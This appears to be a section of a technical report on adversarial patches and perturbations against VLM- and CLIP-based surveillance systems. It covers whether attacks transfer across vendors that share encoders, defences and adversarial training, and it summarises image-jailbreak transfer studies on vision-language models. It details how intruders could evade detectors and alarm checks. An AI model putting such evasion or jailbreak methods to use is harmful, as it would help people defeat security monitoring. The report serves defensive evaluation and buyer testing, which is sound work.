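Neither an open class list nor a language model reliably protects against patches. Vulnerability varies more within each group than between the groups, so a site operator learns little about a product's robustness from knowing that it contains a VLM. A low attack success rate is also weaker evidence than a high one, because the attack may have been poor rather than the model robust.

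The VLMs that return no box write their answers differently from those that return a wrong one. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 start a box with a special token, and if the patch suppresses that token, no box follows. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text whether or not they detect the person, so the patch can only move the box. Their "no box: 0.0" result is therefore weak evidence that they still detect the person. Every test picture contained a person, so the test could not measure how often these models draw a box in an empty scene.

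Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because other software can detect that a box is missing. That makes sense for a robot told to approach a person, but in surveillance the harm depends heavily on the site's alert rule. For a perimeter camera, a missing box looks the same as an empty scene. A misplaced box would still trigger an alert for any person in view, though it could cause errors under a rule about a restricted zone. On the street pictures, the Tiny version of Grounding DINO failed to place a correct box for 62.1 per cent of people, but returned no box for only 8.8 per cent.

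The confidence threshold mattered even more for Grounding DINO:

| Threshold | Grounding DINO, Tiny | Grounding DINO, Base | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 3.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| 0.3 | 63.6% | 54.9% | 18.2% |
| 0.4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 23.1% |

The patch evidently lowered the detection scores for most people without bringing them near zero. A lower threshold would therefore recover many of the missed people, but the test did not measure how many false boxes it would add. A site might accept the extra alerts at a fence where almost nobody walks.

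### Asking with several prompts

An attacker with a copy of a closed-set detector knows which output the patch must lower, because the model has a fixed output for "person". With an open-vocabulary detector, the site chooses the prompts, and it could use "person", "worker" and "safety helmet" and raise an alert if any of them matches. An attacker who doesn't know the prompts might compute a patch for the wrong ones. But some sites will keep a publicly documented default, such as "person" in NVIDIA's alert workflow.

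Even a secret list may add little protection if one encoder serves every prompt. As *Robust CLIP* (2024) points out, once the prompts are fixed, the image embedding alone decides CLIP's classification. If all embeddings have length 1 and a patch changes the image embedding from $x$ to $x'$, the score with prompt $t$ changes by

$$s(x',t)-s(x,t)=(x'-x)\cdot t$$

The change $x'-x$ is the same for every prompt. Two prompts with similar embeddings therefore lose similar amounts. In a toy example with embeddings of two numbers, the patch changes $x=(0.8,\,0.6)$ to $x'=(0.28,\,0.96)$:

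| Prompt | Text embedding | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| "pedestrian" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| "safety helmet" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.94 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the original prompt and its synonym both fail, but the prompt for something the person is wearing still works. Prompts that describe different visible things should help more than synonyms. However, an intruder may not wear a helmet, and an attacker could compute a patch against many prompts at once.

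Detectors that mix text and image early might benefit more from varied prompts, because a new prompt also changes the image features. Liang and colleagues did not test this, since they reworded the prompts only for the VLMs. They kept each patch the same and tried four ways of asking for the person:

| VLM | Wording used to compute the patch | Range over all four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 39.2–57.0% |
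| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 28.0–57.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 9.2–42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 17.1–20.1% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 1.3–14.3% |

Rewording the prompt nearly removed the patch's effect on LFM2.5-VL but hardly changed it on Qwen3-VL. On MiniCPM-V, the most robust model in the main test, the patch worked better with every new wording than with the one Liang and colleagues had used to compute it. Testing only the original wording would therefore have greatly overstated that model's robustness.

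The results do not show what happens if a system uses all four prompts and accepts any correct box. For InternVL3, the attack's success rates against the four prompts were 57.7, 29.0, 45.9 and 28.0 per cent. If the failures were independent, all four prompts would fail together for about 2 per cent of people. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 28 per cent. The site would need to count joint failures to find out which figure is closer. Extra prompts used this way cannot add misses, but each one can add false alerts and takes more computing time.

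Attackers can also prepare for unknown prompts. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) tested whether one altered image could mislead a VLM under many different prompts. Attacks made with simple methods transferred to other prompts only to a limited extent, but a method designed to work across prompts did significantly better. Varying the prompts may therefore stop a simple attack but fail against an attacker who planned for it.

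### From a digital picture to a printed patch

Pasting a patch into a photograph is quick and lets a tester repeat the same conditions exactly. A real patch must also still work after printing, in changing light, and at different distances and viewing angles. *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, 2026) reports that printed patches misled VLMs in physical tests.

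*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses digital tests to predict the results of physical ones. It reconstructs real places in three dimensions from photographs, adds a fixed patch to an object and computes how the scene would look from other positions. When checked against physical captures in seven scenes, its overall success rates agreed with the captures to 99.3 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent for ordinary pasted-on patches.

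The error was larger than average in close views from the side, where the pasted-on test could predict a high success rate even though the real patch almost never worked. This happens because software that pastes a patch flat onto a picture may keep its front visible when a real patch would be turned away. Across the reconstructed scenes, success rates often fell sharply outside a narrow range of views. Yuan and Zhang therefore recommend mapping the conditions under which a patch works instead of reporting a single success rate.

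A patch that hides someone in 30 of 40 frames does not stop an alert that needs only one detection, but it might defeat a rule that requires an unbroken track. A search system that stores one crop per person may also use one of the 30 frames in which the patch worked.

### FrameShield: attacks on video anomaly systems

Some systems look for anything abnormal in a video rather than for a named object. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) attacked two such systems that use language models. Holmes-VAU contains the VLM InternVL2-2B, and LAVAD uses BLIP-2, a captioning model with a CLIP image encoder. Both systems describe the video in words before judging whether it is abnormal.

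These were faint digital changes to whole frames, not patches, made with full access to the models. The attack steered descriptions of normal video towards an accident and those of abnormal video towards an all-clear. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame receives a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

| System | ShanghaiTech, before → after | UCF-Crime, before → after |
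|---|---|---|
| Holmes-VAU | 95.6% → 16.0% | 88.9% → 14.2% |
| LAVAD | 91.0% → 21.4% | 80.3% → 18.7% |
| FrameShield | 89.5% → 87.1% | 80.2% → 78.7% |

Scores far below 50 per cent mean that the attack mostly reversed the ranking, placing normal frames above abnormal ones. They do not measure the share of intrusions that a guard would miss, because the attack made normal frames look abnormal as well as making abnormal frames look normal, and an intruder needs only the second effect.

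The changes were also extremely small, with no pixel value moving by more than half a step on the usual 0–255 scale in the paper's standard setting. Saving the frames as ordinary video could round many of these changes away. The result shows how fragile the models are when an attacker controls their input, but it is weak evidence about whether an object carried past a camera could fool them.

FrameShield's own defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples with the correct answers. It uses an encoder from X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video, and compares each short chunk of video with the words "normal" and "abnormal". If $f$ is the chunk's feature vector and $t_a$ and $t_n$ are the text embeddings for "abnormal" and "normal", the anomaly score is

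$$S=\frac{e^{f\cdot t_a}}{e^{f\cdot t_a}+e^{f\cdot t_n}}$$

With dot products of 2 and 1, the score is about 0.73, and the software marks any chunk above 0.5 as abnormal.

Each training video has only one label, so a video marked "abnormal" may contain long normal stretches. Earlier methods train on the highest-scoring chunk of each video. An attack computed from that chunk changes little in the rest of the video, so the model never learns to resist attacks on the other chunks. FrameShield first trains a standard model and uses it to label every chunk. Because some of those labels are wrong, it also creates anomalies with known positions by distorting a moving region in normal videos. It then trains the whole model, including the encoder, on attacked versions of all the chunks.

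Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered video. Without it, the same design scored 97.4 per cent on ShanghaiTech and 87.8 per cent on UCF-Crime, 7.9 and 7.6 points higher than the hardened model, but its scores fell to 5.4 and 9.3 per cent under attack. The hardened model was also poor at identifying when an abnormal event happened. On the abnormal UCF-Crime videos alone, its AUROC was 60.1 per cent before the attack and 53.4 per cent after, not much better than guessing.

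Nafez and colleagues gave the same adversarial training to VAD-CLIP, which keeps CLIP's encoder unchanged and trains only the parts added to it. Under attack, it scored 15.4 per cent on ShanghaiTech, compared with 87.1 per cent for FrameShield. They attribute the low score partly to the unchanged encoder. A vendor that builds on a public encoder and trains only its own added layers may therefore be unable to repair a weakness in the encoder.

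### Finding and covering the patch

Many defences against adversarial patches are designed to find the patch and paint over it before the image reaches the detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences using 94 patches and 94,000 images. All 11 detectors in the comparison were closed-set.

The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that patches meant to hide people reduced the average precision for people from 92.7 on clean images to 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 by removing parts of the image that differ from what it learned from clean images. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per image and lowers average precision on clean images to 89.4. Another defence, PAD, reached 76.1 on patched images but takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for live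 video.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet did more to restore person detection, so accuracy in finding patches was a poor measure of protection. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) uses a VLM as a patch detector and reports 98 per cent accuracy when the prompt includes examples of known patches and attacked images. That figure does not measure whether a person detector would work afterwards, and the VLM may itself be open to attack.

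Defences also did badly on patches unlike those they were trained on. After Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on their larger collection, its average precision on two kinds of patch it still had not seen rose from about 50 to above 70. A site should therefore test a defence on patches that the supplier did not use for training.

The team also photographed 30 printed patches, giving 540 frames. The attacks weakened with distance, and defences that had worked well in digital tests generally worked on the printed patches too. PAD was an exception because it sometimes misidentified people as patches and covered them, which would cause a security camera system to miss them.

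Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only against patches up to a stated number and size. Against a single patch on the detector YOLOv3, the certified defence ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet, which is not certified. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that simple filtering, such as compression and blurring, gave limited protection in earlier patch tests on robot-control models.

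An attacker who knows which defence the site uses is a more serious problem. Zheng and colleagues found that patches computed to evade the defence could substantially bypass many of the methods, though PAD held up relatively well. Average results against ordinary patches therefore cover attacks that are easier to stop.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training changes the detector itself, so there is no separate filter for an attacker to bypass. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues combine strong changes in small areas with faint noise over the whole picture, and compute new changes and noise as the model learns. Their main test used Faster R-CNN, a closed-set detector, and attacks adapted to each defence. The last two columns refer to computed patterns that cover a whole outfit, shown on a simulated person.

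| Defence | No attack | Patch | Clothing pattern 1 | Clothing pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi, another filter | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The figures are average precision, and those without an attack were measured on the photographs from the patch test. PBCAT lost less than one point on those photographs when they were not attacked, and it scored highest against all three attacks, although it had not been trained on the clothing patterns. Training on patches alone gave 35.4 against patches, slightly worse than no defence. Adding faint noise to the training made much of the difference, so it is useful to train on both kinds of attack together, even though they are separate threats.

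Against the patch, PBCAT raised DN-DETR from 2.4 to 56.3, but FCOS only from 53.9 to 58.0. Both detectors are also closed-set. The physical evidence consists of four videos of people in patterned clothing, whom the trained Faster R-CNN detected in most frames. The gains may not carry over to Grounding DINO, where training would also have to preserve the match between regions and thousands of possible prompts.

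Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful, concluding in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* that adversarial training alone is not enough. They trained YOLOv10, another closed-set detector, on a patch, computed a new patch against the hardened version, and repeated this for five rounds. Training only on the latest patch gave poor protection. Keeping the earlier patches in the training set helped, but newer patches still reduced detection, and the hardened models recovered only part of their normal performance.

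The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bayer and colleagues trained each model on a small, fixed set of patches, whereas PBCAT computes new changes against the model throughout training. A detector can learn to recognise a few known patches without becoming robust to others. The studies also used different detectors and attacks, and even with PBCAT, detectors performed much worse on patched pictures than on unpatched ones. A supplier that says it uses adversarial training should therefore state whether it trained on a fixed set of patches, and give results for patches computed against the finished model.

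For VLMs, researchers have mostly hardened the vision encoder. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trains CLIP's encoder once and substitutes it for the original encoder in VLMs such as LLaVA, which avoids separate training for every task. The method targets faint changes, so it needs to be tested separately against patches. The overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some such training makes CLIP worse on ordinary pictures, and that other methods try to keep the new embeddings close to the old ones. A search product that adopts a hardened encoder would still have to recheck its thresholds and might have to recompute every stored embedding.

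## Does a shared backbone let one attack work on several vendors' products?

If several vendors build on the same public vision encoder, an attacker could download it, find something that disturbs it, and use the result against all their products without having seen any of them. Researchers call this transfer: an attack made on one model also works on another. The argument that it would happen across vendors needs four premises:

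1. Vendors build on the same few public encoders.
2. A change that disturbs a public encoder also disturbs the systems built on it.
3. The effect survives fine-tuning, other model sizes, cropping, video compression and real viewing conditions.
4. The disturbed model decides whether an alarm reaches a guard.

A formula shows where products can differ. For a scene $x$, product $k$ gives the output

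$$y_k=g_k\big(f_k(c_k(x))\big)$$

where $c_k$ covers the camera, compression, cropping and resizing, $f_k$ is the encoder, and $g_k$ is everything after it, such as a comparison with a query, a language model or an alert rule. Suppose two products have the same $c$ and the same $f$. If an altered picture of a person produces exactly the same features as a picture of an empty road, both products must treat it as an empty road, however different their later stages are. Between vendors, $c_k$ and $f_k$ are at best similar, and the dispute is over how similar they need to be.

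### What the vendors' disclosures establish

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes building on public pre-trained encoders as standard practice, but only as background and without counting how many systems do so. Among surveillance products, the clearest case of related models is Milestone's Hafnia and NVIDIA's alarm checker, which both come from the Cosmos Reason family. Axis and Verkada disclose too little about their search models to show whether they share a backbone.

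The main objection is that vendors have many encoders to choose from. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) drew on 64 CLIP-style encoders in *X-Transfer Attacks* and tested their attack on nine others, so at least 73 exist. If two vendors each picked one of these at random, they would pick the same one about 1.4 per cent of the time. Real vendors surely favour a few popular models, which makes a match more likely, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

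Two VLMs with different names may contain the same vision encoder, and two products with the same VLM may run versions that differ in every weight. To check what products share, a buyer can ask each vendor for the encoder's exact name and version, the size of the images it receives, and whether the vendor changed its weights. The buyer can also ask for a cryptographic hash of the weights file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. Matching hashes prove that two products contain the same file, but different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

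### One encoder, more than twenty systems

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) altered images using only a public CLIP encoder and no information about the systems they were targeting. The changes were faint, at most 8 steps per pixel on the usual 0–255 scale. They then gave the images to more than 20 systems built on CLIP, which performed segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection, captioning and question answering.

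They repeated the test with a second CLIP encoder of a different design. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, while ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network, an older type that combines neighbouring pixels step by step. The table shows some of the scores. Each task has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| System and its encoder | Unaltered | Altered using ViT-B/16 | Altered using ConvNeXt-L |
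|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation (ViT-B) | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| SAN, segmentation (ViT-L) | 57.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| ZegFormer, segmentation (ViT-B) | 41.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| FC-CLIP, segmentation (ConvNeXt-L) | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Detic, detection of new classes (ViT-B) | 27.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| CORA, detection of new classes (ResNet-50) | 35.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA, captions (ViT-L) | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
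| LLaVA, questions (ViT-L) | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

The attack was usually stronger when it used the same encoder as the target model, as the rows for SAN and FC-CLIP show, but it often did serious damage with a different encoder too. ZegFormer's performance fell slightly more with the non-matching encoder.

Detectors' scores fell most on "new" classes, those missing from their own training. Under the stronger attack, they kept 14 per cent of their normal score on these classes, compared with 29 per cent on familiar ones. Hu and colleagues explain that a detector relies more on CLIP for things it never learned itself. Finding such things is the reason to buy an open-vocabulary detector. Detic is also the detector that Iranmanesh and Liu considered safe from misleading text, so resistance to misleading text does not show that a detector resists altered pixels.

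The shared weakness seems to come more from CLIP's training than from its architecture. When Hu and colleagues used encoders of the same design trained to sort pictures into fixed classes, the changes to the images transferred much less well. The systems also tended to make the same mistake. In one example, most of them reported a person when shown an altered picture of a dog. If two products with the same encoder both report an intruder, the second report therefore adds less confirmation than the site's operators might expect.

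Two studies from 2025 support the premise with other encoders and tasks. In one, Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the encoder, without using the part of the system that performs the task. CLIP's accuracy in naming the main object in a picture fell from 56 per cent to 0.03. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, the score for finding other pictures of the same building fell from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easy queries. The largest version of DINOv2 held up best, but its score still fell from 85.2 to 7.4.

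Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the problem. A classifier built on the smallest DINOv2 model scored 96.3 per cent on clean pictures, 95.8 after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5 after blurring. The most effective version of the attack reduced its score to 0.1 per cent, with a typical change of only about 2.5 steps per pixel.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, counted a search as failed when the right picture was missing from the first ten results, which matches the definition used earlier. After their attack on a CLIP encoder, 98 per cent of text queries on COCO failed. They altered every picture in the collection, whereas an intruder would alter only their own, so the figure does not carry over directly to a site's recordings. The same approach reduced BLIP-2's caption score on COCO from 1.29 to 0.07.

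With a copy of the encoder, the attack by Silva and colleagues reduced CLIP's accuracy on 1,000 pictures to zero. Two earlier attacks that did not use the encoder's internal workings left accuracy above 40 per cent. A vendor therefore gains some protection by keeping its encoder's name secret, provided the attacker cannot guess it or succeed with a similar encoder.

The strongest objection to this premise is that disrupting a system's encoder does not always make its answer wrong. In the test by Hu and colleagues, question-answering systems kept an average of 67 per cent of their normal accuracy. Pulfer and colleagues got a similar result with the VLM PaliGemma. Its accuracy fell from 95.9 to 76.0 per cent on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9 to 41.6 per cent on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers.

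Alarm checks also ask yes-or-no questions, but this result is less reassuring for them than it looks. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so PaliGemma lost more than 40 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models often answer from the wording of the question and rely less on the picture. A verifier that did this might reject a true alarm, since several VLMs tend to call unusual scenes normal. None of the three studies tested alarm footage.

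### What fine-tuning changes

A vendor that fine-tunes a public encoder no longer uses the same model that the attacker downloaded. How much this protects the vendor depends on how many weights it changes. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA, a common method of light fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to some layers.

Pulfer and colleagues used three public encoders to compute changes to pictures, then tested the altered pictures on fine-tuned copies of those encoders. The table shows the copies' accuracy in per cent.

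| Public encoder | Not fine-tuned | Light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Full fine-tuning made the attack mostly useless, but light fine-tuning hardly helped. This is the best evidence against the argument, since a vendor with enough footage could fine-tune its encoder so that an attack built on the public version would mostly fail. However, the team fine-tuned on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and tested classification rather than search. A search product also has to keep its image embeddings aligned with the text encoder, which limits how far the vendor can change them.

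Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on video in *From Pretrain to Pain*. They took VideoMAE, a public video encoder, and attacked four systems that use it to find when an action happens in a long recording. Three of the systems use the encoder unchanged, and their scores fell from about 50 to below 1. The fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes the encoder, and its score fell from 53.2 to 3.1.

Fine-tuning helped AdaTAD more against simpler attacks. One older method left it with a score of 21, compared with 7 to 8 for the systems with an unchanged encoder. A vendor that tested only the older method would have greatly overestimated how well fine-tuning protected against the newer one. AdaTAD also used a light form of fine-tuning, so its result fits the pattern that Pulfer and colleagues found. A buyer of a product such as Hafnia can judge this risk better from whether Milestone changed the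 vision encoder's weights, and how many of them, than from the 75,000 hours of video behind the product.

### Transfer between sizes and families of encoder

Encoders that learned by the same method form a family. CLIP-style encoders are one family, and DINOv2 belongs to another that learns from pictures alone. Within the CLIP family, transfer can be strong. Huang and colleagues computed a single faint pattern, added it to every picture in several collections, and tested it on nine encoders that had played no part in computing it. The nine included five of OpenAI's CLIP models and one SigLIP model. They measured the share of normal performance that each encoder lost:

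$$\text{loss}=\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score on a task. Averaged over the nine encoders, the loss was 75.6 per cent in classification and 65.8 per cent in finding the right picture for a text query. If a search normally puts the right picture first for 40 queries in 100, a loss of 65.8 per cent reduces that to about 14. The average loss varied with the subject, from 57 per cent on one set of everyday objects to 98 per cent on another collection with a hundred classes.

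Silva and colleagues found almost no transfer within the same family. Their attack on a CLIP transformer removed the right picture from the first ten results for 96 per cent of queries on the Flickr30K collection. The same attack succeeded for only 2.3 per cent of queries against a convolutional CLIP model, and for 1.0 and 1.7 per cent against ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models from outside the CLIP family. They concluded that this weak transfer limits the threat in practice.

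The two results are compatible if transfer depends on the attack as much as on the encoders. Silva and colleagues started from one encoder, while Huang and colleagues drew on a pool of 64 and changed pixels more, by up to 12 steps each. When Huang and colleagues used only one encoder, the average loss in classification was 48.4 per cent. Poor transfer from a single source encoder is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

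Transfer between families seems to be much rarer. Pulfer and colleagues compared 18 encoders trained by several methods and found only occasional transfer, with no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between different sizes of the same encoder, but still unreliable. A vendor that moves from one size of DINOv2 to another may therefore still be vulnerable to the same attack.

The direction of transfer also matters. *X-Transfer Attacks* reports that changes computed on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers, while those computed on transformers could work against convolutional encoders. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) also found that success depended on the pair of models and could differ when source and target were swapped. So if an attack computed on product A's encoder fails on product B, one computed on product B's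 encoder may still work on product A.

One attack can also work on several products that share no backbone. Misleading text can do this, as SCAM showed for CLIP-style models, because it exploits their common ability to read and does not need matching weights. Buying from two vendors with different encoders may reduce a site's exposure to computed patterns, but the same text could still fool both products.

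### Why disrupting a model is easier than dictating its answer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known negative result on transfer. It tested image jailbreaks, which are images meant to make a VLM give useful answers to harmful requests, on more than 40 open VLMs. Every image worked against the model it was computed for but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision encoder. Images computed against eight VLMs at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

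The team then tried easier cases, using VLMs that had started from identical weights and differed only in extra training data. The images partly worked, raising a score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the original target. Continued training weakened the effect. An image made for the model after one pass through the training data scored about 40 per cent by the end of the third pass, not far above the 30 per cent that the model scored without a successful attack. Only images computed against eight models closely related to the target came near the maximum score, and they failed on a related model that had an additional training stage.

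Different goals may explain why this result differs from the one on CLIP, where a single pattern disturbed nine unseen encoders. Huang and colleagues counted any loss of performance as success, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues needed the VLM to write a particular kind of text.

Geometry explains part of the gap. In a space with $H$ dimensions, the similarity score between two random directions is typically about

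$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For embeddings of 512 numbers this is 0.035. Suppose an attack turns a person's embedding in a random direction. The new embedding has almost nothing in common with the old one, so it no longer matches "person", which is enough to disrupt the system. But it also has almost nothing in common with any answer the attacker might want, so the attack can't dictate the result. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but there are still far more ways to produce a wrong answer than to produce the particular wrong answer the attacker wants.

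Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a second explanation. They distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its internal vectors. Two networks can compute the same function while representing everything differently inside, as if one had rotated the other's internal space. A change to the input harms both equally. If an attacker instead pushes the internal vectors in the direction that does most damage to the first network, the effect on the second is

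$$\frac{\text{damage to second network}}{\text{damage to first network}}=\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and its rotated version. For a random rotation the typical size is again $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, which is about 2.5 per cent with 1,000 dimensions, and half the time the push helps the second network instead of harming it.

They tested this on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers, while changes to internal vectors mostly failed to transfer. They argue that altering a VLM's input picture amounts to changing internal vectors, because the connecting network converts the picture before it reaches the language model. This would explain why sharing an encoder did not help Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks transfer, since each VLM had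 learned its own conversion. Image jailbreaks did transfer between VLMs whose converted vectors lined up closely.

The failed jailbreaks offer little reassurance for surveillance. An intruder who wants to evade a search or an alert only needs to disrupt the encoder by changing its input, and this type of attack transfers. Evading an alarm check falls between disruption and a jailbreak. The intruder needs the VLM to give a specific answer, "no", but there are only two possible answers, and a disrupted model may answer "no" by default.

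Later results have also weakened the negative finding. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used only public encoders and got commercial models to describe attacker-chosen content that was not in the picture. That goal is closer to fooling an alarm check than jailbreaking is.

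Commercial models still seem harder to mislead than open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective against them and attributed this to the larger gap between them and the public models, though its own method improved the results on all three commercial models tested. Lu and colleagues used the public encoder SigLIP to alter videos and measured the share of correct answers about actions that became wrong. It was 76 per cent for the open VLM LLaVA-NeXT, 49 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33 per cent for GPT-5 mini, even though the videos were altered more strongly for the two commercial models. Many surveillance products use open VLMs, so the figure for LLaVA-NeXT may be more relevant.

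### From altered files to an object in front of a camera

The results on shared encoders come from digital changes to image files or video frames. An intruder on foot can bring only a physical object, and there is much less evidence that one object would disrupt several products.

Faint changes are also fragile. Suppose an attack raises one pixel by 8 steps and lowers its neighbour by 8. If the software halves the picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, the two changes cancel out. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack stops working after resizing or flipping, which limits its effect in practice. Hu and colleagues designed theirs to tolerate some rescaling, so such attacks need not be this fragile, but they did not test it with video compression or with a print filmed by a camera.

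A patch avoids some of these problems because its changes can be large. But each product prepares images in its own way, and this alone could make two products with identical encoders respond differently to the same patch. A system like Axis's search would embed a crop of the person. If that crop is 200 by 500 pixels, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels makes up 10 per cent of it. In a whole frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the same patch makes up about 0.5 per cent, and if the software shrinks the frame to a width of 480, the patch shrinks to 25 by 25 pixels.

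There is little direct evidence on whether one patch can fool several models that share an encoder. Liang and colleagues computed a separate patch for each model, so their test did not measure transfer. Huang and colleagues found in a supplementary experiment that encoders hardened against faint changes did not resist patches. A product built on a hardened public encoder may therefore inherit its weakness to patches along with its protection against faint changes.

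Research on older detectors gives another reason to doubt that one attack would work on several products. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) notes that attacks can be difficult to transfer between detectors, because detectors are trained differently and may rely on different features. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World do not use CLIP's vision encoder, so a pattern computed on that encoder has no obvious way to affect their person detection.

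### When the disturbed model has the last word

A successful attack on a shared encoder would do most of its harm in products that let the VLM dismiss alarms. A product that only uses the VLM to describe alarms would still pass the alarm on, but with a misleading description.

Premise 4 therefore depends as much on configuration as on the product, because two sites with the same software may handle rejected alarms differently. The best support for the premise is that NVIDIA's blueprint provides for rejecting alarms and other companies build on it, but nobody has published how many sites rely on the model's verdict alone.

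Later processing in a product can also compensate for the model's errors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) is the closest available example, because it tested commercial products in cars and not just the models researchers usually attack. Some attacks from earlier research worked every time against certain functions of certain products, but overall success rates were much lower than that research had suggested. One likely reason is a common design the paper calls spatial memorisation, in which the system remembers a sign after detecting it. An attack that hides the sign for only part of the car's approach therefore fails if the system detects it even once.

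An alert that stays active after one detection would protect a video system in a similar way. A search that stores one embedding per person lacks this protection because later frames do not correct the embedding.

### Do varied products and frequent updates protect sites?

An opposing view is that it is harder to make one attack work on several of today's products than it was on several older detectors. Vendors combine detectors, encoders, language models and rules in different ways, and often replace the models. An object that disrupts this year's version of a product may no longer do so after the next update.

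Several findings suggest that one attack may not work across vendors' products. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their attack images lost most of their effect as the same VLM was trained further, and full fine-tuning largely defeated the attack by Pulfer and colleagues. Jia and colleagues describe differences in architecture, encoder and training as an obstacle to attacks on commercial models. NVIDIA has also changed the default VLM in its blueprint twice within a few releases.

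But an update helps only if it changes the part the attack disturbs. A new language model attached to the same vision encoder may leave the weakness in place. NVIDIA, for example, kept its default detector when it changed the VLM. Vendors of search products have a reason to keep an old encoder, since replacing it means recomputing every stored embedding, a large job for a company with as many as Verkada has. Sites that keep their video network off the internet may also update rarely.

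Updates can increase the number of vendors running the same weights. If several vendors follow the same public model from one version to the next, they all move to the new weights at about the same time, and an attack on the new version reaches all of them. Huang and colleagues found that attacks transfer between encoders with different designs and training data, which suggests that switching to another CLIP-style model may not remove the weakness either.

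The stronger argument for the rival view is probably that vendors' pipelines vary. Differences in cropping, frame size and alert rules affect any physical attack, whether or not the encoder is the same. The comparison with older detectors is less convincing, because vendors that trained their own closed-set detectors also had varied products, and attacks were already hard to transfer between those detectors. No study discussed here measured both generations under the same conditions, so there is only indirect evidence for either claim, that newer products are safer as a group or that they are more exposed.

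### The comparison that would settle the matter

A brief search of research papers found no study that tested the same physical object on several commercial video surveillance products. The search did not cover the trade press, and vendors may have run such tests privately. The traffic-sign study shows that such a test is feasible and that its results can differ a lot from those of tests on bare models.

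A useful test would group products by their encoder. Vendors would have to disclose it to the testers in confidence. The groups could be:

- products that use a particular public encoder unchanged
- products that use fine-tuned copies of that encoder
- products with an encoder from another family
- older products with a closed-set detector

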